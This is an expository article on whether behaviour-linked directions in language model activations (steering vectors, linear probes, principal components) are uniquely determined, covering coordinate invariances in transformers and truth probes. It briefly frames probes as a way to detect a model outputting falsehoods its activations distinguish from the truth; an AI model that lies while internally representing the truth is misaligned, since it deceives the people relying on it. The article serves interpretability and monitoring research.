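# Identifiability of behaviour-linked directions in neural network activations

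## Directions in activation space and what it means to identify one

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers study those intermediate numbers to learn how the network produces its behaviour. They often look for a direction that goes with a particular behaviour. To find one for lying, for example, they collect prompts on which a language model lies and prompts on which it tells the truth, compare the numbers inside the network, and summarise the difference as a single vector. Researchers have published such vectors for refusal, sycophancy, sentiment and personality traits, and use them to monitor models and change their behaviour.

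Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one vector or leaves many equally good ones. The concept comes from statistics and econometrics, where it concerns whether data could determine a model's parameters even in principle.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A list of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, and h(x) is the activation for input x. For example, d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model from Meta and one of two models that Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) studied in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. "The activation" for a prompt therefore means the activation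 at a chosen layer and token position, often the last token.

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes an update from a running activation and adds the update back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can add their own vector to it at some layer and let the later layers process the result. This technique is called steering.

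The difference between two activations is the displacement from one point to the other. A direction is a vector considered without its length, so (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) give the same direction, while (−3, −1, −2) gives the opposite one. All the combinations of a few directions form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. A basis is a set of axes for describing a space or subspace, and even a plane has infinitely many bases.

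Projecting the point (3, 1, 2) onto the plane of the first two axes moves it to the nearest point in that plane, (3, 1, 0), whose coordinates within the plane are (3, 1). Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees within the plane makes them point along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, so the coordinates become (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, and (−3 + 1)/√2, about −1.41. The projected point has not moved, and its length is still √10, since the squares of the coordinates sum to 10 in both cases (9 + 1 and 8 + 2).

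A quantity is invariant under a change of coordinates if the change leaves it the same. Rotating the axes leaves the projected point and its length the same, but it can change the point's first coordinate, which is 3 here. Whether a quantity is invariant depends on which changes are allowed. With the skewed axes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the same point has coordinates (2, 1), and the sum of their squares is 5 instead of 10. The point and the plane have not moved, but summing the squared coordinates is only a reliable way to get the squared length when the axes are perpendicular and of unit length.

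### Three ways to find a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labels, for example "true statement" and "false statement". It computes a score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, describe the two-class version as a linear map from an activation to a logit, a score that the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts into a probability. Training picks the w and b that make the average prediction error on the labelled examples as small as possible. The vector w is a readout vector. It scores activations and is not itself an activation or a difference between activations, although researchers often draw it in the same space.

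The difference of means needs no training. Given a distribution P of prompts that show the behaviour and a contrasting distribution Q, it is

v = E_P[h(x)] − E_Q[h(x)],

where E stands for the average over all prompts in the distribution. In practice researchers average over a sample; Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. The result is a displacement, so it makes sense to add it to an activation: steering with strength α replaces h(x) by h(x) + αv. That addition moves the score of any linear probe by α(w · v), which is the simplest link between the two kinds of vector.

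Principal component analysis works without labels. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ], a d-by-d matrix that describes how the coordinates of the activation h vary together around their mean μ. The variance of the activations along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The first principal component is the u that maximises this variance, and each later component maximises it among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first k components span a k-dimensional subspace. The calculation does not refer to behaviours such as honesty or refusal, so any link between a component and a behaviour comes from the choice of inputs and from what the researcher notices afterwards.

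### Identifiability and sampling error

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, take the standard definition from a statistics textbook by George Casella and Roger Berger. A parameter θ is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of data. In symbols, with p_θ for the distribution that θ produces:

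if p_θ = p_θ′, then θ = θ′.

This condition is often too strict. A weaker version requires only that if p_θ = p_θ′, then θ and θ′ are equal up to a named equivalence, such as a change of sign. All the answers that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives colour as an example. A red-green-blue code and a hue-saturation-value code can describe the same image exactly, so the image alone is not enough to determine which code its maker used.

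Sampling error is a different problem from non-identifiability because more data reduces it. Suppose an instrument reports the sum of two unknown numbers, a + b, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 readings has one of 0.02, so with enough readings it becomes clear that the sum is 5. But a = 1 and b = 4 produce exactly the same distribution of readings as a = −10 and b = 15, so the sum is identifiable but the separate numbers are not, however many readings are taken. As Reizinger and colleagues note, identifiability results generally assume infinite data and fully converged training, which excludes sampling error.

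Sampling error and non-identifiability can look alike in real experiments, since both lead to different vectors from different runs. Collecting more data is a partial test, because it reduces sampling error but not non-identifiability. The test can miss non-identifiability if the fitting procedure contains a tie-breaking rule, such as a preference for the shortest vector. In the example above, that rule always returns a = b = 2.5, so the answer is stable across runs even though the data do not determine it.

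Nelson and colleagues adapt the definition to neural networks by considering every parameter setting that achieves the lowest possible expected loss. If the activations of any two such settings match after some transformation from a specified group, the activations are identifiable up to that group. (A more general version permits a small mismatch, ε.) Different groups correspond to different degrees of ambiguity, and Mueller and colleagues use a similar scale when evaluating interpretability methods.

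| Identifiable up to | What may differ | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Lengths, angles and axes | Dimensions of subspaces; whether a flat boundary separates two groups |
| Rotation and reflection | The coordinates of each point | Lengths, angles and distances from the origin |
| Reordering and rescaling of axes | The order, sign and units of the axes | The line along which each axis lies |
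| Reordering and sign changes | The order and sign of the axes | Each axis line and the scale along it |

Even the last grade leaves the order and sign of the underlying variables undetermined, which is usually harmless. Nelson and colleagues point out that a set of underlying variables has no natural order, and that there is no reason for an object's horizontal position to increase from left to right rather than from right to left.

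They also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability concerns whether the same training procedure would give the same representation each time, up to the named group. Structural identifiability, which they trace to a 1950 paper by the econometricians Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, concerns whether the representation matches what generated the data. For example, if x is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and y is exactly x², the best-fitting straight line is y = 2x − 1/3. With unlimited data, the fit will always return this one line, even though no straight line generated the data.

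### Two sources of ambiguity

One reason a direction in a network can fail to be unique is that different parameter settings can compute the same function in different coordinates. Suppose the first number in an activation is 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 4. A second network could store 6 instead and multiply it by 2, and the product would be 12 in both. In general, if an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, and the next layer's weights change from W to WA⁻¹, then WA⁻¹Ah = Wh and everything downstream is the same. A steering vector v in the first network corresponds to Av in the second, which may point in a different direction. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates one of the theorems that give conditions under which models with equal output probabilities can differ only by an invertible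 linear map in the representations that feed their outputs.

The other source of ambiguity arises within a single network with fixed weights. Suppose the later layers use only the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation. Adding (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 0, 7). Their difference, (0, 0, 7), lies in the null space of the later computation, the set of directions along which changing a linear map's input doesn't change its output. An experimenter who judges steering vectors only by the model's output can't distinguish the two. Probes have a similar ambiguity, because the labels can't determine a probe's weight along a direction in which the activations never vary.

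Venkatesh and Kurapath distinguish the two arguments, noting that the first requires new weights and so cannot be carried out by steering a frozen model. A released model has one set of weights, which settles the first ambiguity for anyone working only with that model, though only by convention. The ambiguity returns when researchers compare directions across models, or treat an angle in the stored coordinates as a fact about the function the network computes. The second ambiguity remains even when the weights are fixed, and its size depends on what counts as evidence. For example, someone who inspects the steered activations as well as the outputs can distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 7).

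### From a contrast to a concept

A difference of means between two named prompt distributions has neither ambiguity. Once the network, layer, token position and distributions P and Q are fixed, v has exactly one value, assuming the averages exist. The only uncertainty is sampling error. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this kind of quantity an estimand, meaning the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly, and the procedure that approximates it from data an estimator. Here v is the estimand, and the difference between the sample averages is the estimator.

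The claim that v is the model's honesty direction goes further. Suppose the honest prompts all come from quizzes, the dishonest ones all come from sales calls, and the difference of means is (3, 1, 2). Honesty might contribute (2, 0, 1) and the quiz setting (1, 1, 1), or honesty might contribute (0, 1, 0) and the setting (3, 0, 2). Both pairs, and many others, add up to the same difference. More prompts of the same two kinds would measure that difference more precisely but would not separate the two contributions. Comparing honest and dishonest answers within quizzes would help, but only if honesty shifts activations in the same way in other settings.

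Joshi and colleagues also argue that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available data, a method cannot recover them as separate quantities. More broadly, they object that questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" leave the target unstated. The target might be whether honesty can be read from the activations, or whether changing the activations would change how honestly the model answers. These are different estimands, and high probe accuracy is evidence only about the first.

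### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify searching for directions by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. The phrase spread quickly after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022.

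The survey adopts Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, all the features a network uses correspond to linear directions, while in the weak form, some do. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several, including the circular representation of the days of the week in language models.

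The weak form, that some features are linear, is much harder to refute, because a defender can reply that any nonlinear feature was never among the "some". Taken literally, it is also too easy to confirm, since a single linear feature in a single network makes it true. Researchers fitting a probe need evidence that their particular feature is linear, and examples from other features or networks do not provide it. Lee and colleagues add that features with the same name can differ between studies. "Gender" may mean the step from "king" to "queen" in one paper and a stereotype about nurses in another. Evidence from an old model also may not carry over to a new one.

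Their proposal is to test one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. A feature y(x) counts as linearly represented if there exist weights W and an offset b for which

E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

with the loss and the tolerance ε chosen in advance. If the loss counts classification errors, the condition is that some linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate claim, and supporting it requires an intervention: change the activation in a specified way and check that the output changes as it should.

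A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows why the feature must be stated precisely. They trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached accuracies of only 62 to 75 percent, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The first result alone could have been mistaken for evidence against a linear representation.

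Stated this way, the hypothesis can fail, which is an improvement on the weak form. But it requires only that some W and b exist, not that the pair be unique. Two readout vectors pointing in quite different directions can both meet the tolerance, and the feature then counts as linearly represented even though the data identify no single direction for it.

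## Two networks with the same outputs and different coordinates

It is easy to rewrite a network's weights so that its activations change but its outputs stay the same. It is harder to determine how much the activations of two networks can differ if their outputs are always the same. For two language models with identical outputs and sufficiently varied vectors, the final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map, sometimes with a constant shift.

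### What matching outputs imply about the final layer

A next-token predictor assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Write f(x) for the final-layer activation after text x. The model also stores an output vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary (many papers use the word "unembedding"). The score of y is the dot product f(x) · g(y), and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

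p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose model 1, with f₁ and g₁, and model 2, with f₂ and g₂, give the same probabilities for every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, derived the consequence in a few lines. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide one probability by the other. Z(x) cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). Since the ratios match across the models,

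(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b)) · f₂(x).

One equation of this kind says little about an activation with d coordinates, so choose d pairs of tokens. Put the difference vectors side by side as the columns of a d-by-d matrix, L₁ for model 1 and L₂ for model 2. The d equations become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f₂(x) = A f₁(x), with A = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so a single invertible map takes every activation in model 1 to the corresponding activation in model 2.

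Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that such pairs exist the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, which is rarely a problem for language models because their vocabularies are much larger than d. The difference vectors must also be linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because randomly initialised vectors are dependent with probability zero. However, training could still push the vectors close to a lower-dimensional subspace.

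*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a version that starts from equal scores instead of equal probabilities. If the activations span all d dimensions and both matrices of output vectors have rank d, then exactly one invertible matrix A relates the activations, and the output vectors change by the inverse of its transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Softmax allows some additional freedom, because adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores for a text by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the model also adds a constant bias to each token's score, the activations can shift by a constant vector too, which makes the relation affine (a linear map plus a shift).

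Roeder and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a small word-embedding model with two-dimensional representations. The two sets of points looked different, but a fitted linear map aligned them. They also report that alignment improves with more data, larger networks and longer training. Such tests need many more inputs than dimensions, because with no more inputs than dimensions, an invertible map can generally match any two sets of activations, related or not. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite this result, from a 2019 paper by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. It could be a problem with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, but not with thousands of points in a plane.

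### When the vectors do not span the space

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition. Suppose, for example, that the activations in a three-dimensional model use only the first two axes, while the differences between output vectors use only the first and third. An activation might be (3, 2, 0) and a difference (4, 0, 5). Their dot product is 12, all from the first coordinate. Another model could replace the 2 with −50, or with any function of the text, however irregular, and still produce the same probabilities, so matching outputs determine only the first coordinate.

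In the general case, let P_F be the projection onto the span of the activations and P_G the projection onto the span of the output differences. The part of the activations that affects the output probabilities lies in a subspace M, the image of P_F P_G. The part of the output differences that affects them lies in a subspace N, the orthogonal complement of the null space of P_F P_G. M and N always have the same dimension, and in the example both are the first axis. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps relate their projections onto M and onto N, and the two maps together preserve the dot products. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. Equivalent models can have different widths, such as d = 3 and d = 2. The dimension of M is the same for every model in an equivalence class, so it is a property of the output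 probabilities.

They then ask which linear properties every equivalent model must share. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a question q to append to it, such as "What is the written language?" The model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix B and an offset c with

P f(s followed by q) = P (B f(s) + c)

for every text s, where P projects onto a subspace for choosing among the possible answers. If this holds for a yes-or-no question such as "Is the text written in English?", a linear probe on the activation for the text alone can reproduce the relative probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after reading the question. Provided that the answer subspace lies within N, and the part of f(s) that B uses lies within M, either every model with the same output probabilities has the property or none does. A finding of this sort in one model therefore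 extends to all its equivalents.

Parallel differences are less reliably shared by equivalent models. In a well-known example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within N, the steps are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is proportional to that of "lucky" and "luckiest" across all texts. This depends only on outputs, so it is true of every equivalent model or of none. Outside N, the steps can be parallel in one model but not in another.

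Published plots for many models nonetheless show parallel differences between whole vectors. Most of these plots use principal components, so large arbitrary components outside N would dominate the variance and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues therefore infer that such components are small in trained models. They suggest that researchers may happen to choose widths for which the diversity condition holds, or that training or architecture may favour a small part of the equivalence class, but they leave the question open.

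Separately trained models also never match exactly. A model of fixed width may be unable to represent the true distribution of text, and softmax gives some probability even to sequences that never occur. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of the result, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear alignment. The error depends on how close the matrix of output vectors is to losing a dimension.

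### Displacements and readout vectors

Suppose the map from model 1 to model 2 is A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in model 1, but in model 2 they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 4 − 1 = 3. Both have length √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 and the angle is about 53 degrees.

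A readout vector has to change in the opposite way. The probe w = (1, 1) gives the activation (3, 2) a score of 5. In model 2 that activation is (6, 2), and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score, 3 + 2. Units of measurement work like this too: converting kilograms to grams multiplies every weight by 1,000 and divides every price per unit by 1,000, and the bill stays the same. In symbols, when h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av and a readout vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw, because

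(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h.

If the coordinates also shift by a constant, the shift cancels out of any displacement, because a displacement is a difference. The probe's offset b can absorb the shift.

Displacements and readout vectors are different kinds of vector, but computers store both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to compare them as if they were the same kind. In model 1, the displacement and the readout vector are both (1, 1), and their cosine is 1. In model 2, the displacement is (2, 1) and the readout vector is (0.5, 1), and their cosine is 0.8. Their dot product, which is how much adding the displacement raises the probe's score, is 2 in both models.

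Researchers sometimes add a probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector. This means adding (1, 1) in model 1 and (0.5, 1) in model 2, but the latter corresponds to (0.25, 1) in model 1's coordinates. The same method therefore produces different interventions in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues prove that, without further information, the only rule for turning readout vectors into displacements that works under every invertible map in two or more dimensions is the one that always returns zero. If the coordinates can differ only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, a probe's direction can safely be used for steering, but its length can't, because doubling all the activations doubles displacements and halves readout vectors.

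### Which quantities survive

Yao and colleagues take each quantity that interpretability papers commonly report and work out the largest family of coordinate changes that preserves its meaning. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Changes of coordinates | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Affine maps (any invertible linear map, plus a shift) | The span of the centred activations; their rank, meaning the number of dimensions they occupy; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of an intersection |
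| Similarities (rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling) | Cosines between directions; principal angles, which extend the idea of an angle to pairs of subspaces; the leading principal subspace; which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts) | Norms and distances; the magnitude of a steering vector; a rank that counts dimensions above a fixed variance |

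Affine maps include similarities, which include isometries, so anything preserved by all affine maps is also preserved by the other two. A span is preserved in the sense that applying a map to the activations applies the same map to their span.

Principal components are further down the table than differences of means, even though both methods return a direction. If model 2's activations are A times model 1's, its difference of means is also A times model 1's, but its principal components need not be. Suppose model 1's activations have variance 1 along the first axis, variance 2 along the second and no correlation, so the first principal component is the second axis. Applying diag(2, 1) multiplies the variance along the first axis by 4. The variances are now 4 and 2, so the first principal component is the first axis.

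An analysis with several steps can mix these requirements. A researcher might estimate a direction by a difference of means, compare it with another by cosine similarity, and then choose a steering strength from its norm. Each step is legitimate, but the final claim is guaranteed to hold only under isometries. Work on refusal, for example, uses the same vector both at its original length and normalised to unit length. Yao and colleagues allow strong assumptions but propose that authors state which changes of coordinates their conclusion is supposed to hold under, since a claim that holds under more of them is stronger.

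The same reasoning constrains probe design. If a linear probe can recover a property in model 1, then some linear probe gives identical scores in model 2. A probe limited to ten coordinates may have no such equivalent, because the change of coordinates can spread the property over hundreds of them. Lee and Kondor consider probe families with a finite number of adjustable coefficients that combine linearly. They show that the only such families stable under all affine maps are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, which is one for linear probes.

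### Inside the transformer

All the identifiability results above concern the last layer, where only a linear map and a softmax separate the activation from the output. Lee and colleagues criticise the use of last-layer theory to justify claims about earlier layers. Activations in earlier layers reach the output through many nonlinear steps, so two networks with the same outputs need not have linearly related activations there. We can still work out which changes of coordinates someone could make at a middle layer by rewriting the weights. Any claim about the function a network computes must remain true under those changes.

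In most transformers, few changes of coordinates in the residual stream preserve the outputs, because the network normalises the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen models, divides an activation by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The map diag(2, 1) multiplies the root mean square of (3, 4) by 1.44 and that of (4, 3) by 1.71. No fixed change to the later weights can compensate for a factor that varies with the input, so this map changes the outputs. Rotations preserve the root mean square, but each gain applies to a particular axis. If the gains are 1 and 3, a rotation by 45 degrees mixes the two coordinates, and no pair of gains on the new axes has the same effect.

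*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies which rotations and reflections of the coordinates leave a transformer's outputs unchanged. If engineers first multiply the RMSNorm gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, any rotation is allowed. If the gains stay where they are and no two coordinates share the same gains at every normalisation, only signed permutations are allowed, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some. None of the five public models Sweeney checked had two coordinates with identical gains at every normalisation. LayerNorm, a variant that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, allows reordering and flipping all the signs at once, but not flipping them individually. In numerical tests, allowed changes altered the outputs of seven models by at most about 0.0001, while individual sign flips in GPT-2, which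 uses LayerNorm, altered them by more than 100.

Signed permutations and rotations both preserve lengths and angles, so cosines in the residual stream pass this test. A statement about "coordinate 17" fails, because the same quantity might be minus coordinate 203 in an equivalent network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because Sweeney's theorem classifies rewritings that respect the form of the architecture but doesn't prove that two transformers with the same outputs must be related by such a rewriting.

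A network's outputs also don't determine the relative lengths of its activations at different depths. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that for any positive numbers a_ℓ, one per layer, there is a network with the same outputs whose residual stream at layer ℓ is a_ℓ times the original. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 3 and the next block adds 1, giving 4. Doubling the stream makes the coordinate 6. The block's input is normalised, so it still computes 1, and doubling its output weights makes it add 2, giving 8. Multiplying that sum by 1.5 gives 12, so the stream is scaled by 2 before the block and by 3 after it.

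Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. No output score changed by more than 0.000014, but one measure of how strongly layer 19 influences the final layer exactly doubled, so the size of that measure cannot be a property of the function. Mazaheri notes that multiplying by 1.5 requires a scaling factor on the residual path. A standard transformer doesn't have one, so the rescaled network computes the same function with a different architecture. The argument therefore doesn't apply if only standard transformers are compared. Rescaling doesn't change cosines within one layer.

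Queries and keys can be transformed much more freely without changing the network's outputs. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a query q and by another to get a key k, and the dot product q · k determines how much weight one token gives another. The basic design doesn't normalise q or k before taking the dot product, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves all the dot products unchanged. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and so do q = (2, 2) and k = (1.5, 1). This transformation can change the angles between keys, but it doesn't change the residual stream.

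Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that this reduces the freedom to a separate rotation and scaling for each pair of coordinates. Since the scales can differ from pair to pair, cosines between keys still have no fixed value. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Two networks with identical outputs could discard different tokens. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, and they suggest a distance that avoids the problem:

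d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂).

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and Λ cancels out of it.

### The causal inner product

Angles at the final layer can also be defined from something that changes along with the coordinates. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one such definition in 2024, called the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the output probabilities are the same under every invertible A, so researchers may choose whichever A gives a useful geometry. Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language.

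In practice the calculation uses the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes it as a covariance-adjusted product, which for two concept vectors u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The causal inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening, a linear map that gives the output vectors the same variance in every direction. In the running example, the readout vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) in model 2, where their ordinary cosine is −0.6. If the output vectors' covariance Σ is the identity in model 1, it is diag(0.25, 1) in model 2. The causal inner product there is 0.25/0.25 − 1 = 0, so the two vectors are again perpendicular. Multiplying a readout vector w by Σ⁻¹ also converts it into a vector that transforms as a displacement.

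Other geometries are also independent of coordinates. For example, weighting the vocabulary by how often each token occurs would give a different Σ and different angles. The case for Park and colleagues' choice therefore depends on the claim that separable concepts are perpendicular in their geometry. They reported this for a range of concepts in Llama 2 7B, including gender, translation and country–capital pairs.

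Lee and colleagues recount the main objection, from Satvik Golechha and co-authors, that we should expect directions to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Whitening can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, even without causal separability. A small inner product is therefore weaker evidence that concepts are independent. This objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which takes values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. Park and colleagues later tested a more specific prediction about hierarchies, that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", and contrasted it with random vectors. Lee and colleagues reply that the random comparison fails to be perpendicular for the trivial reason that a vector is never perpendicular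 to itself.

### One trained network

Yao and colleagues accept that a released model's weights fix the angle between any two directions, which might make all of this seem irrelevant to someone who works only with that model. But they argue that the angle is a fact about those weights and the procedure that produced them, so anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from it has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. They say researchers rarely do this.

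Sweeney's comparisons of public models suggest what such a check might find. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely kept their coordinates, with 96.2 to 100 percent retention in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. For models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, a signed permutation fitted between their full residual streams predicted held-out activations worse than a constant would, and only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates had a stable partner. These results concern individual coordinates, and angles could be stable across runs even if coordinates are not, because a rotation preserves every angle while mixing all the coordinates.

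### Whether the architecture forces linear structure

Marconato and colleagues left open why trained models look more linear than their outputs require. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture is responsible. Linear maps connect the parts of a transformer, including the final output matrix and the matrices that carry information between tokens in attention. Suppose such a map recovers a feature from the activation h through a weighted sum w · h. If two contexts give the same value of this sum, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information relevant to the feature therefore lies in a subspace that depends on w and not on the context.

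Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that a linear map recovers the feature, and the theorem does not show that features such as honesty meet that condition. The choice of subspace also depends on the coordinates. For w = (1, 1), moving along (1, −1) does not change the sum, and the line perpendicular to that direction runs along (1, 1). Changing coordinates by diag(2, 1) maps (1, −1) to (2, −1), which still has no effect on the sum, and maps (1, 1) to (2, 1). But the line perpendicular to (2, −1) runs along (0.5, 1). In equivalent networks, the directions that do not affect the sum therefore correspond, but the perpendicular lines said to "contain" the feature do not.

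Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output matrix. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. With some random seeds the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A nonlinear output stage evidently allows representations that linear probes can't use. The experiment covers one small task and only the activations just before the output, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers of a language model. Even when the probe succeeded, it used a circle, which spans a plane rather than a single direction.

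## Probes for truth and the meaning of their weights

A language model can output a falsehood even when its activations distinguish that falsehood from the truth. Researchers therefore train linear probes on the activations to separate true statements from false ones, partly hoping to detect lies that they couldn't detect from the text alone. Even when such a probe works, its weight vector may not be the model's truth direction. A typical training set leaves most of the weight vector undetermined, and even with unlimited data the best weights can point well away from the direction in which the activations for true and false statements differ.

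### Fitting the probes

To fit a logistic probe, a researcher runs the model on n labelled statements and saves one activation h_i for each, with a label y_i of 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe converts its score s_i = w · h_i + b into a probability p_i that the statement is true. Training then minimises the average loss

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

A true statement contributes a loss of about 0.11 if the probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being true, and about 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of every true statement's activation to w and subtracts a small multiple of every false one's. The multiples are larger for statements the probe currently gets more wrong.

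A difference-of-means probe uses as its weights θ, the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. It classifies a statement with activation h as true if θ · h is above the midpoint between the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. When the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements, they use the score θᵀΣ⁻¹h instead, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

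### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark compared the methods on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built most of their datasets from simple templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". For other datasets, they added "not", replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two statements with "and" or "or". They also adapted three existing collections of more varied claims.

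*The Geometry of Truth* chose which activations to probe using pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". It copied single activations from the model's run on the true prompt into its run on the false one and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Activations at the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect, so the probes used activations from those positions.

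A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect probable text. In the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. Negation reverses this relationship, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and had either likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth probes must also use something other than probability.

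Probes often transferred well in the two larger models. Those trained on both "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translation statements correctly, whichever fitting method the researchers used. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separated true from false city statements and the axis for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were roughly perpendicular in a middle layer, and aligned in later layers.

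Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and close association (as between "Beijing" and "China"). Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate by t and association shifts the second by a. The difference of means is (t, a) for the city statements and (t, −a) for their negations, since there the true statements pair a city with the wrong country. The cosine between the two is

(t² − a²)/(t² + a²),

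which is −0.8 for t = 1 and a = 3, zero for t = a, and 0.8 for t = 3 and a = 1. The two datasets together determine a plane, and averaging the two differences gives (t, 0). This would explain why training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. The averaging cancels only features whose relationship to truth reverses, however, and any feature that goes with truth in both datasets remains in the average.

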